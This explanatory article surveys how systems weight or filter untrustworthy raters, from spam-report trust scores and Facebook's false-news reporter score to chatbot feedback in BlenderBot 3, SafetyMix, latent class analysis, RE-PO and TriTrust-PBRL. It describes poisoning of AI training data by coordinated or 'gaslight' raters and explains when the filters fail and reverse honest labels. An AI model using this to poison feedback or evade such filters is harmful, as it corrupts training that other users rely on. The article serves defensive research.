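The method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The team rated it nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods providers already used to find hijacked accounts that send spam. Calculating its detection rate would also require the number of hijacked accounts it missed.

Even a very low false positive rate can affect many people. If 0.17% is the share of honest accounts that the method flags, a provider with 100 million honest users would wrongly flag 170,000 of them, or about 15% of a list of 1.1 million. Dropping those users' votes does them little harm, but locking their accounts would be a serious mistake.

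*CopyCatch* (2013) describes a similar method that Facebook was then using against fake popularity. It searched billions of "likes" for groups of accounts that liked the same pages at around the same time. Researchers have since applied the idea to model training by looking for contributors whose updates to a shared model are suspiciously alike.

### Facebook's score for people who flag false news

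The Washington Post's *Facebook rating trustworthiness of users* (August 2018) reported that Facebook had spent the previous year developing a trust score from zero to one for its users. Facebook let people report news stories as false, but Tessa Lyons, the product manager in charge of fighting misinformation, told the newspaper that people often did so because they disagreed with a story or wanted to hurt a particular publisher.

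Lyons would confirm only that the score used a person's record of past reports, according to The Next Web's *Facebook implements trust scoring for all users* (2018). The Week's *Facebook is rating your trustworthiness* adds that Facebook checked reports of false news with a third party. Cloudmark's reporters instead gain trust by agreeing with one another. An outside check can give credit to a user who was right when most others were wrong, but it is slow and expensive, so it can cover only a small fraction of the stories people report.

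Lyons said that Facebook had no single unified reputation score for each person, and that the number was not an absolute measure of credibility but one of thousands of behavioural signals the company considered. Some coverage missed this distinction. CJR's *Facebook has a trustworthiness score for you, but it’s top secret* (2018) reported that every user received a score. Lyons's account fits a narrower tool that estimated how far to believe a person's reports of false news, not how honest they were in general. Outsiders could not check which description was right.

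Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. CJR complained that Facebook was scoring people while hiding the criteria. Users could not see their scores, so they had no way to challenge a wrong one. Facebook said that publishing the criteria would help people game the system. The Next Web accepted that this was Facebook's reason but expected untrustworthy users to try to game it anyway.

Secrecy does offer some protection, because someone who knew that 22 good days would earn an account full trust, and that one false vote would remove nearly all of it, could plan an attack around those numbers. But a spammer can still learn a lot by sending a message to accounts he controls, voting on it from some of them and checking whether the next copy reaches the inbox. This is much harder with a chatbot, because the effect of a vote may appear only after the next round of training, mixed with the effects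 of everyone else's votes. Secrecy would probably protect a chatbot's developer better than it protects a spam filter, but it would also make it harder for honest users to notice that their feedback no longer counted.

Some systems let scores recover automatically, which partly replaces an appeal. In Zheleva and colleagues' system, users never see their scores either, but someone who loses trust because the group was wrong can earn it back by agreeing with the group on other messages. This works for an occasional disagreement but doesn't help someone who is repeatedly right about something the trusted group gets wrong, such as whether mail in a language few of its members read is legitimate.

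A company could keep its formula secret but tell people when it stops counting their reports and let them ask for a review. But this would also show attackers which of their accounts to abandon. A less risky step would be to publish how often reviewers find that the system has down-weighted an honest user, and whether this happens more to some groups than others.

### What companies disclosed later

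Later disclosures come mostly from patents, which show what a company designed but not necessarily what it ran. *Systems and methods for reporter-based filtering of electronic communications and messages* (Zheleva, 2016), a patent AOL owned, describes filtering mail with a confidence value for each person who reports it. *User trustworthiness* (Pujara, Ramarao et al., 2016), a Yahoo patent, covers trust scores that change with a user's own input and with input from other accounts. It sorts accounts into trusted groups for particular actions, so an account could be trusted for one action but not another. Its inventors include Dasgupta, who worked on the study of hijacked accounts.

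*System and Method for Improving Detection of Bad Content*, a patent application from the security company Proofpoint (Blando, Bubulka and colleagues, 2022), instead uses a reporter's reliability score to decide which reports the company evaluates first. A report from an unreliable person waits longer but keeps its full value if it proves correct. This is gentler than down-weighting, as long as the company eventually evaluates every report. Otherwise, people with low scores never get the chance to prove themselves right.

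### From spam reports to ratings of AI answers

There is usually a right answer to whether a message is spam. If nearly everyone who receives an advertisement for counterfeit pills calls it spam, a person who keeps voting "not spam" is probably careless or dishonest. AI answers often have no single correct rating, because honest users want different things. If Cloudmark's rule of penalising disagreement were applied to these ratings, it would gradually remove whichever group was smaller among the trusted raters. The users hand-picked at the start would have a disproportionate influence on which group that was.

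Cloudmark's handling of newsletters suggests a partial remedy. When trusted raters disagree on a question, a developer could mark it as contested and leave it out of everyone's trust score. The ratings could still go into training, since disagreement among honest people is useful information about what they want. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so the developer would have to show some answers to several users to find these disagreements.

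Facebook's outside check would work for chatbot feedback only on questions with a settled answer. A user who judges those answers accurately hasn't shown that their taste in poems should count for more, so the Yahoo patent's separate groups for separate actions would suit a chatbot better than a single trust score.

Looking for coordinated groups may carry over best to chatbot feedback, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right label. Chatbot users rarely vote on the same item, so the developer would have to compare the topics and wording of their conversations instead. Innocent groups can also look coordinated. For example, thirty students with the same homework may ask the same question on the same evening and all dislike the answer.

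Mistakes are also harder to undo in a trained model. Cloudmark can delete a fingerprint within seconds of learning that the votes behind it were false. A model trained on false votes is still affected by them after the developer lowers the attacker's score, so the developer may have to restore an earlier version or retrain without those votes. A spam filter's operator can therefore act on early reports and correct mistakes later, but a chatbot's developer has good reason to hold back new feedback until there is more evidence about its source.

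## Separating helpers from trolls in chatbot feedback: BlenderBot 3 and SafetyMix

The clearest published case of applying user-level trust to a chatbot's training data comes from Meta, which opened BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022. BlenderBot 3 was a research demonstration that came out before ChatGPT, and current models are far more capable.

Adults in the United States could talk to BlenderBot 3 on a public website, mark its messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and give a reason for a thumbs-down. Meta planned to train later versions on these conversations and expected some visitors to sabotage the data. Its researchers used "helpers" for people who took part in good faith and "trolls" for those who gave wrong labels or abusive input, whether on purpose or through carelessness.

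### A test with known trolls

Developers can only measure how well a filter finds trolls if they know which users are trolls. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) therefore built SafetyMix, a test with simulated users, in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. Each user submits messages labeled safe or unsafe (roughly, toxic or offensive). A classifier trains on these labels, and the test measures how often it misclassifies new messages.

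The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that Meta had collected from crowdworkers for an earlier study. Half were ordinary. For the other half, the workers had tried to write messages that were difficult to classify. About 10% of the pool was unsafe. From this pool, Ju and colleagues constructed helpers, who label ordinary messages correctly, and six kinds of troll:

| Kind of troll | Messages | Labels |
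|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | A set share reversed |
| Master | Difficult, safe and unsafe | A set share reversed |
| Lazy | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | A set share random |
| Safe | Mixed difficulty, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe | Mixed difficulty, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight | Difficult, unsafe only | Always "safe" |

Half the users were helpers and half were trolls. The training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user, so it included roughly ten helpers and ten trolls. Most products would have a much lower proportion of trolls and a much larger dataset.

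### Judging the label or judging the user

The filter has to work without knowing the correct labels, so Ju and colleagues used cross-validation. They split the training data into three parts, trained a classifier on two, and used it to predict the labels in the third. They repeated this until each part had been held out once. Each classifier predicts labels only for messages it wasn't trained on, so it can't reproduce a troll's wrong label by memorizing it. If the classifier confidently predicts that a message is unsafe but the user labeled it safe, the user's label is suspect.

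A per-example filter acts on each label separately, removing or reversing the most suspect ones. But a classifier trained on a small dataset, half of it from trolls, makes many mistakes, and an honest label on an unusual message looks just like a troll's label on an ordinary one.

User-level filters also consider what else the same person submitted, and Ju and colleagues tried three. The bluntest calculates how often the classifier disagrees with a user and removes everything from that user once the share passes a threshold. A more selective version uses the record to identify suspects and then judges their labels one by one, so that a troll's occasional correct label can stay. The third is a soft version that blends the two kinds of evidence:

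score(x) = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·g(the user's other examples)

Here f(x) measures how suspect the label looks by itself, g is the average for the user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. A higher score means less trust. If α is 0.3 and a mildly suspect label has an f(x) of 0.6, the score is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81 when the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.32 when they average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, a per-example filter would remove the label in both cases, while the blended score would remove it only in the first.

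Ju and colleagues write that setting α to 0 gives the per-example method, but under their formula this happens at α = 1. Setting α to 0 ignores the label itself and uses only the rest of the user's record. Anyone who reuses the method should follow the formula.

Judging a user by several labels separates trolls from helpers better than judging each label alone. Suppose the classifier disagrees with 70% of a troll's labels and 30% of a helper's, and that its mistakes are independent. A per-example filter would catch 70% of the bad labels and remove 30% of the good ones. A filter that removes users when the classifier disagrees with at least six of their ten labels would catch 85% of trolls and lose 5% of helpers. With three labels per user and a threshold of two, it would catch 78% of trolls and lose 22% of helpers. For a session with a single rating, it would do no better than the per-example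 filter.

Developers usually set aside a validation set, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In SafetyMix, trolls had contributed to this set as well as the training set, so both need filtering. The code that Ju and colleagues released first cleans the training set by cross-validation and trains a classifier on the result. It then uses that classifier to clean the validation set and trains the final classifier on both cleaned sets.

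For standard trolls, the results were clearly in favour of judging users:

| Treatment | Error rate, standard trolls |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% |
| Best per-example method | 19% |
| Best user-level method | 12% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 8% |

Perfect removal would cut the error rate by 23 points. The best user-level method cut it by 19 points and the best per-example method by 12. Each was the best of several methods, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The methods also need tuning on the validation set, and the blended score has two settings to tune, the balance α and the cut-off.

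An overall error rate can also hide the most important kind of mistake. The test set had 900 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones, so a classifier that called every message safe would have an error rate of only 10% while missing all the abuse. Anyone who repeats this test for a product should report missed abuse and false alarms separately.

### Why filtering made gaslighting worse

Gaslight trolls submit only difficult unsafe messages and always call them safe. Without a filter, they caused an error rate of 21%, lower than standard trolls did. The rate rose to between 28% and 38% with the user-level filters.

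The cause is the small number of honest labels on unsafe text. If gaslight trolls contribute 100 messages, the training set has 100 unsafe messages labelled safe. If the helpers' 100 messages have the same mix as the whole pool, about ten of them are unsafe and correctly labelled. The trolls' labels on unsafe text then outnumber the helpers' by about ten to one, although the two groups are the same size. Even if half the helpers' messages were unsafe, the ratio would be two to one.

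A classifier trained on two-thirds of this data learns to label such messages safe. On the remaining third, its predictions match the trolls' labels and contradict those of helpers who call similar messages unsafe. Ju and colleagues found that the per-example filter and the blended score removed mostly honest labels in this setting, leaving a smaller training set with a larger share of troll labels.

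Averaging over a user's record amplifies whatever bias the test of individual labels has, so it then makes the error worse, although it helped against standard trolls. Suppose the classifier disagrees with 60% of a helper's labels and only 40% of a troll's. With the same threshold of six out of ten, the filter now removes 63% of helpers and 17% of trolls.

This matters for chatbots because real attackers choose their topic. They need only a majority of the ratings on that topic, rather than a majority of all users, and few honest users may ever rate an answer about an obscure company or an invented animal. The filter failed against the troll in SafetyMix that most resembles a targeted poisoning attack. A developer could reduce the risk by training the checking model only on labels from trusted people, so that suspicious users can't influence the model used to judge them. But the developer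 would need trusted labels on the attacked topic, and may not know in advance which topic that will be.

### A small check on real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tested the filters on 527 messages from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3 and reported similar results, with user-level methods performing better. This may show that the advantage didn't depend on the simulated trolls. Real people don't reverse a fixed share of their labels, so a method that worked only on that behaviour would probably have failed on these conversations.

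The sample of 81 conversations was too small to show much more. At an error rate of 20%, sampling error on 527 independent messages would be about 3.4 percentage points in either direction. The actual sampling error is larger because each conversation supplied six or seven messages on average, and messages from the same conversation are not independent. A sample this small is also unlikely to include a coordinated campaign.

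The visitors may have been unusually polite as well. Ju and colleagues published their paper on the day BlenderBot 3 launched, so their conversations must predate the launch. A follow-up from the same group, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), reports that a small advertising trial before the launch attracted much less hostile behaviour than the public site did. After press coverage, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. The share of trolls can therefore change within days, and a threshold that worked in a trial may be wrong once the product makes the news.

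### Hostile people who gave honest ratings

Xu and colleagues analysed far more data, 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months after the launch. Users had given at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 19% of them. The team called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of about a quarter of the conversations. They admit the 5% threshold is fairly arbitrary.

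Paid crowdworkers then judged samples of the chatbot's replies, three workers to a reply, without relying on the user's own rating. The figures below give the share of replies that the majority of workers called good:

| User's rating of the reply | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.8% | 35.6% |
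| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 44.0% | 50.0% |

When abusive users complained that a reply was off topic or made no sense, the workers confirmed the complaint at least as often as they did the same complaints from polite users. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in hostile conversations was genuine. A trust score based on how people talk to the chatbot would discard many of these useful complaints.

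Praise in adversarial conversations was less informative. Replies that got a thumbs-up were good more often than unrated ones, by 6.9 percentage points in standard conversations but only 4.3 points in adversarial ones. Hostile users were also less reliable when they called a reply inappropriate. These differences are another reason to keep a separate trust score for each kind of feedback, as Yahoo's patent does for different actions.

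The table also shows how much sincere people disagree. Even in standard conversations, the workers rated as good more than half of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical. A paid worker reading a conversation later has to guess what the user meant to ask.

### What the filter added to BlenderBot 3x

The team used the data to build BlenderBot 3x, an improved version of the chatbot. As part of this work, they trained versions of a reward model on 94,428 user reactions, on 22,928 labels from paid workers, and on both. They cleaned the user reactions with the bluntest filter from the SafetyMix study, which removes all of a user's feedback when too much of it disagrees with the cross-validated predictions.

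| Training labels for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings, unfiltered | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, filtered by user | 82.0% |
| Paid workers' labels | 88.8% |
| Paid workers' labels and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

The filter raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, about a sixth of the gap between users' ratings and paid labels. Even this gain is uncertain, because the team set aside 8% of the paid labels for testing, about 1,800 at most, and on a test set that size each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly one point.

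The test also favoured the paid labels, because the correct answer was whatever three paid workers unanimously agreed on. A user who wanted something different from the workers counted as wrong, so some of the remaining gap may reflect legitimate disagreement.

Adding the filtered ratings to the paid labels improved accuracy by only 0.4 points, and accuracy on a separate safety test fell from 90.4% to 87.6%. Xu and colleagues don't report results for the paid labels combined with unfiltered ratings, so the filter's effect on these results is unknown.

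In trials with a smaller version of the chatbot, using users' ratings to train a reward model worked better than training the chatbot on them directly. Direct training raised the share of replies that the main reward model classified as good from 83.3% to 85.1%, but it made the replies less like those that experts had written. The team then trained a separate reward model on users' ratings and used it to label all the chatbot's past replies. Training on those labels raised the share to 89.5% and made the replies slightly more like the experts'. Predicting ratings from many users' examples probably averages out some individual carelessness, but it wouldn't average out a coordinated bias.

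For the full-size BlenderBot 3x, the team used a different rule. They labelled the chatbot's past replies as good or bad with the reward model and an updated safety classifier. If the user had written anything unsafe during the conversation, they discarded the replies labelled good and kept those labelled bad. The chatbot could therefore learn what to avoid from an abusive conversation without learning to imitate the replies it gave there. The rule ignores users' ratings, so it doesn't filter out people who write politely but deliberately give misleading ratings.

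Paid workers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Users' thumbs-up rate also rose, from 2.12% of messages to 3.47%. These results show that a developer can train successfully on open public conversations with this kind of filtering. It is unclear how much the filtering contributed, because the procedure also included three rounds of training on the chatbot's good and bad replies, and Xu and colleagues didn't test the full-size model without the user rule.

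### When trolls outnumber helpers

Cross-validation relies on helpers mostly agreeing and on trolls being too few or too inconsistent to form a consensus. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, argues that a coordinated attack breaks this assumption. If most users reverse their labels in the same way, the classifier learns the reversed labels and treats the helpers as trolls. Ilagan lacked the computing resources to test cross-validation directly, but the gaslight result supports the argument, since those trolls dominated the labels on unsafe text and turned the filter against the helpers.

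Ilagan's alternative comes from the automated marking of essays. Exam boards face a similar problem when they train marking software, because some human markers are strict and others lenient. They give each essay to several markers and use a statistical model to work out how each one tends to mark. Ilagan proposed doing the same with chatbot messages, with several users labelling each one. The small example below adapts Ilagan's essay table to three users and five messages, where a dash means that the user did not see the message:

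| Message | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | – | Safe |
| 2 | – | Unsafe | Safe |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | – |
| 4 | Safe | – | Unsafe |
| 5 | – | Safe | Unsafe |

Majority vote can't settle four of the five messages, because each has one safe vote and one unsafe vote. But Ana and Ben agree on the one message they share, and Carl disagrees with whichever of them he is paired with. This splits the messages into two groups. Ana or Ben calls messages 1 and 2 unsafe, and Carl calls them safe. Ana or Ben calls messages 3, 4 and 5 safe, and Carl calls the ones he rates unsafe.

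Latent class analysis finds such groups when the pattern is less tidy. It assumes that every message belongs to one of two hidden groups, and that each user has a fixed probability of saying "safe" to a message in each group. Fitting the model follows the usual cycle for scoring raters by consensus, except that it estimates two probabilities for each user instead of one level of agreement. The approach is closely related to the Dawid-Skene model, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) dates to the late 1970s and describes as treating the true label as a hidden variable.

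Ilagan illustrates the model with two groups, A and B, that contain 70% and 30% of the messages. User 1 calls 91% of group A safe but only 14% of group B. User 2 tends to do the opposite, calling 35% of group A safe and 73% of group B. Suppose that user 1 calls a new message safe and user 2 calls it unsafe. The two possibilities compare as follows:

group A: 0.7 × 0.91 × 0.65 = 0.414

group B: 0.3 × 0.14 × 0.27 = 0.011

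The message therefore has a 97% chance of belonging to group A. The chance would be 94% with user 1's vote alone, and 88% if user 2 had also voted "safe". The model has learned to treat user 2's votes as evidence for the opposite label, so it becomes more confident in user 1's vote when user 2 disagrees.

This is why Ilagan's title refers to loving diligent trolls. Like Raykar and Yu's formula, the model makes full use of raters who are reliably wrong, while a down-weighting system whose lowest weight is zero can only ignore them.

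Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated twelve annotators labelling retail products, two of them hostile, and compared three ways of combining their votes. Weighting each annotator by past reliability barely improved on majority vote, but the Dawid-Skene model did clearly better, scoring 0.881 against 0.794 in one setting. The study's reliability weights couldn't go below zero, which may explain part of the difference.

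### How well it worked

Ilagan simulated 50 users labelling 200 real messages whose correct labels were known. Five randomly chosen users labelled each message, so each user labelled 20 on average. Trolls made up 50% or 90% of the users. Diligent trolls reversed the correct label and lazy trolls chose a label at random, in both cases on 80% or 95% of the messages they saw. Helpers made honest mistakes on 5% of their messages.

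These settings are enough to calculate roughly how majority vote would do. The table assumes trolls who corrupt 95% of their labels:

| Trolls | Chance that one label is correct | Chance that the majority of five is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% diligent | 50% | 50% |
| 90% diligent | 14% | 2% |
| 50% lazy | 74% | 88% |
| 90% lazy | 57% | 63% |

When 90% of users were diligent trolls, majority vote failed almost completely, but latent class analysis was highly accurate because nearly everyone's votes were informative. If the model has correctly learned whether each person tends to vote correctly or incorrectly, the five labels on a message are equivalent to five independent opinions that are each right 95% of the time, and their majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

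With 90% lazy trolls, only five of the 50 users were helpers, and the method was highly inaccurate, sometimes doing worse than majority vote. On average, about 115 of the 200 messages would have no helper among their five labellers, and only about 14 would have two or more. That leaves little evidence for the model, which identifies reliable users by their agreement with one another. Ilagan found the same pattern after training a safety classifier on the inferred labels, though with only five runs per setting, compared with 500 for the labels alone.

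The calculation takes little computing power because the model uses only the record of who gave which label, not the text of the messages. All 8,000 runs of the label experiment took about 2.2 hours without specialised processors, or roughly one second each. Cross-validation, by contrast, requires training a language model several times before the real training can begin.

Latent class analysis gives each user one fixed pair of probabilities, so it misses an attacker who lies on only one subject, as does a score based on average agreement. Assigning messages to users at random limits the damage. If an attacker controls 10% of the accounts and can't choose which messages they see, his accounts will be a majority of the five labellers on fewer than 1% of messages. If he controls 30%, they will be a majority on 16%.

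The model also treats all messages as equally difficult, so it can mistake an honest person who happens to get difficult ones for an unreliable labeller. Item response theory, which test designers use to compare exam candidates, offers a correction:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a person's ability and an item's difficulty in place of the scores of two answers. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) fitted such models to six crowdsourced datasets without using the correct labels. On most of the datasets, the estimates of ability and difficulty closely matched those from models fitted with the correct labels. The inferred labels were more consistently accurate than those of most rival methods, though not always the most accurate.

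### Telling the helpers from the trolls

Latent class analysis can separate Ana and Ben from Carl, but it can't identify which side is honest. Messages 1 and 2 are unsafe if Ana and Ben are helpers, but if Carl is the helper, those two are safe and the other three are unsafe. Both explanations fit the table equally well, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right. Wullschleger and colleagues call this a label-flip symmetry and deal with it by starting their estimates from the majority vote. That is reasonable for ordinary crowdwork, but if most raters are hostile, the estimates would start from the wrong labels.

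Ilagan instead assumed that the larger group of messages is the safe one. In the small table, messages 3, 4 and 5 form the larger group, so they are safe, Ana and Ben are helpers, and Carl is a troll. This does not depend on how many users are on each side. Suppose a chatbot writes ten replies, eight of them safe, and nine of the ten raters reverse every label. Majority vote mislabels all ten replies. Latent class analysis separates the replies into a group of eight and a group of two, and treating the larger group as safe correctly identifies the nine raters as trolls.

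The assumption shifts trust from the users to the chatbot. It is likely to hold for toxicity, since paid workers judged only 2.4% of BlenderBot 3's replies inappropriate even in adversarial conversations. Ilagan warns that it could still fail for a small batch of messages if most of them happen to be unsafe.

It doesn't help with the paired comparisons that preference training often uses. If a chatbot shows two answers in random order, the left one is better about half the time, so neither group is reliably larger. A developer would need some items with known answers to tell which group of raters is honest. A few might be enough when the groups are clearly separated, because the items only have to identify the honest group, not measure each person's accuracy.

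### Ratings that nobody else sees

Every version of this method needs different people to rate the same items. Ilagan's experiment assigned five people to each message, but two users still had fewer than two messages in common on average. The results improved with more raters per message, but got worse with more users and still five raters per message, because any two users then shared even fewer messages. A popular chatbot has millions of users and usually one rater per reply, so two users rarely rate the same reply.

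The fitting procedure also requires at least twice as many messages as users, and every user must have used both labels. Anyone who has only ever pressed thumbs-up has to be left out. This would exclude a troll who calls everything safe, but also many honest people who rate rarely. When 10% of messages are unsafe, 86% of the labels from Ilagan's helpers would be "safe", so a helper who rates five messages would have a 47% chance of giving them all the same label.

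A developer could create the overlap by showing one user's conversation to others, but people tell chatbots things they would not want strangers to read. Ilagan acknowledges this privacy problem and the fivefold increase in rating work from collecting five labels per message. Meta avoided part of the difficulty with BlenderBot 3 because visitors had agreed that it could release their conversations for research. It then paid crowdworkers to give several opinions on each reply. But a developer that has those opinions may need users' ratings less, as the small gain from adding users' ratings to the reward model suggests.

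A less intrusive way to get overlapping ratings is to occasionally ask chatbot users to compare two prepared answers to a standard question that contains nobody's private information. Developers could use the results to learn how each person rates. These comparisons would have to look like ordinary rating requests, because an attacker who recognised them could answer them honestly and lie elsewhere. Another option is to estimate each rater's reliability while training the reward model, so that ratings of similar answers can partly replace repeated ratings of the same answer.

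## Learning each rater's reliability during preference training

Latent class analysis works only when several people rate the same message, which seldom happens in private chats. RE-PO (September 2025) and TriTrust-PBRL (January 2026) avoid this requirement by estimating each rater's reliability while the model trains, using the model's own predictions in place of other people's ratings. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (July 2026) still needs overlapping ratings, but uses the results in the loss that trains a language model.

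Researchers tested these methods on public datasets and simulated raters, never on ratings from a chatbot's users. All three learn from pairs of answers, so a developer who collects thumbs-up ratings on single answers would have to adapt them.

### RE-PO: the rater's record and the model's prediction

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair has a truly better answer and that each rater picks it with a fixed probability η, the rater's reliability. Training starts by computing the probability w that a given label is correct:

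w = p·η / ( p·η + (1 − p)·(1 − η) )

Here p is the current model's probability that the answer the rater chose really is the better one. With DPO, this is the Bradley-Terry probability. The model then trains on both possible labels, in proportion to how likely each is:

loss = −w·log(p) − (1 − w)·log(1 − p)

Finally, each rater's reliability becomes the average w of all the labels that rater gave, and the cycle repeats. Suppose the model gives a label a 70% chance of being right. The result depends heavily on who gave it:

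| Rater's reliability η | Probability that the label is correct, w | Push on the model, w − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | −0.33 |

The last column follows from the loss, whose slope is proportional to w − p, so training pulls p towards w. Plain DPO treats every label as certain, so it would give a push of +0.30. A rater who is right half the time has no effect. A label from the rater with a reliability of 0.2 pushes the model away from the labelled preference, slightly more strongly than a fully trusted label would push towards it. RE-PO therefore reverses the effect of hostile labels as well as down-weighting careless ones.

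It also reduces the influence of labels that contradict the model. If a label has a 5% chance of being right according to the model, plain DPO gives it a push of 0.95. With a rater of reliability 0.9, w is 0.32 and the push falls to 0.27.

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities already match the true preferences. For at least some of the pairs that the rater labels, the model's preference probability must also differ from 50%. Under these conditions, the likelihood of a rater's labels has a single peak as η varies, at the true reliability.

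This in effect proves that RE-PO can measure raters' reliability once it has a correct standard to compare them against. A developer under attack has a harder problem, because the model has to learn that standard from the same raters it is evaluating.

### What the RE-PO experiments measured

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on pairs of answers to prompts from UltraFeedback. They scored the tuned models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares their answers with those of a reference model. RE-PO raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% on Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% on Llama 3.

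On Llama 3, RE-PO also beat label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount and reached 41.3%. Two losses designed for noisy preferences, rDPO and Hölder-DPO, reached 37.3% and 39.3%, both below plain DPO. The team repeated the test with three other preference losses, and label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of loss and model.

These datasets don't record who gave which label, so the team treated all the labels as the work of a single rater. The seven-point gain on Mistral came from trusting labels less when the model assigned them a low probability, so it isn't evidence that scoring individual people works.

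MultiPref, a public dataset with labels from 227 identified people, is a better test. The length-corrected win rate rose from 36.7% with plain DPO to 41.1% with RE-PO on Llama 3, and from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral. Most raters ended up with reliabilities near 1, but a minority scored much lower, even when the team started everyone at 0.99. It is hard to say how much the raters' identities contributed, because the gains are no larger overall than those on the anonymous data and the team didn't report a run that treated all 227 people as one rater.

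The results also depend on the settings. The team started each rater at a reliability of 0.9 and, with each batch, moved the estimate a tenth of the way towards the rater's latest average. With other starting values or step sizes, the win rate on Mistral fell from 35.5% to between 30.1% and 33.4%, still above plain DPO. Without the length correction, the two smallest step sizes did worse than plain DPO.

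At the recommended settings, an account's trust score starts at 0.9. If the account gives three ratings, each in a different batch, the score moves only 27% of the way to the account's own average in one pass through the data, so a throwaway account keeps most of its initial trust.

To simulate bad raters, the team corrupted a known share of the labels in each of several copies of UltraFeedback. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones, both with one simulated rater and with two, one of whom grew steadily worse. The corruption was synthetic noise, so the simulated raters had no goal or target.

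### TriTrust-PBRL: a consistent liar as a source of evidence

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, worked on robot control. Raters compare two clips of a simulated robot, a reward model learns from their choices, and the robot learns to maximise the reward. (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning.) Their method gives each rater a trust value α that scales the Bradley-Terry model:

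P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( α·(R(A) − R(B)) )

If clip A has a reward two points higher than clip B, a rater with an α of 1 prefers A 88% of the time. A rater with an α of 0 picks at random, and one with an α of −1 prefers A 12% of the time. A vote for B from the rater at −1 is therefore as much evidence for A as a vote for A from the rater at 1.

Training adjusts the trust values and the reward model together. A rater's α rises when his choices agree with the current ranking of the clips and falls when they contradict it. If his choices are unrelated to the ranking, α tends to drift back towards zero. The method also rescales the trust values so that the largest absolute value is 1, and gives raters with α near zero less weight in the reward model's updates. In a walking task with two reliable raters, two random ones and one adversary, the robot's score stalled at about 550 without this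 extra weighting and reached about 950 with it.

The main experiments used four simulated raters, three of them reliable. The fourth either chose at random or systematically preferred the worse clip. No two raters judged the same pair, as is usual with chatbot users. When the fourth rater preferred the worse clip, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time on a robot-arm task called Sweep-Into, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. PEBBLE, which weights all raters equally, and MCP, which blends comparisons to dilute bad labels, had success rates near zero. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the other three methods scored at most 570. The differences were much smaller when the fourth rater chose at random.

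Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not built for a rater who is always wrong. The fairest comparison for their method is a version of the same reward model in which each rater reports the true preference with some probability and reverses it otherwise. RE-PO uses the same formula but a different training procedure. On the walking task, this version of the reward model learned more slowly than their method, levelled off at about 850 and fell to about 700 near the end.

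An adversarial rater can even be more useful than a random one. With two reliable raters and two random ones, adding an adversary gave a score of 533 after 500 comparisons, while adding another random rater gave 263. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

### Which side is honest

As with latent class analysis, the ratings alone aren't enough to identify which raters are adversaries. If every reward and every trust value changes sign, each product α·(R(A) − R(B)) stays the same. Both versions therefore predict the same votes and fit the data equally well, but a robot trained on the wrong one learns to do the opposite of what people want.

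Hosseini and colleagues break the tie through the starting point. They begin with a reward of zero for everything and the same positive trust for everyone, so the first update works much like a plain vote. The larger side sets the direction of the reward, its members then gain trust for agreeing with it, and the smaller side's trust turns negative. The table shows how often this found the correct version in 200 simulated runs, compared with a large random starting reward:

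| Raters | Random start | Start from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

With ten raters, the method found the correct version about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Raters who answered at random had little effect because their answers didn't consistently favor either side. When adversaries were in the majority, the method reversed the honest raters' preferences with high confidence.

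Each simulated rater judged the same number of pairs, so a majority of raters also supplied a majority of the ratings. On a public chatbot, a minority of users can supply most of the ratings, and the number of ratings probably decides the outcome because every rating counts equally in the early updates. A few very active accounts could then outvote many occasional users.

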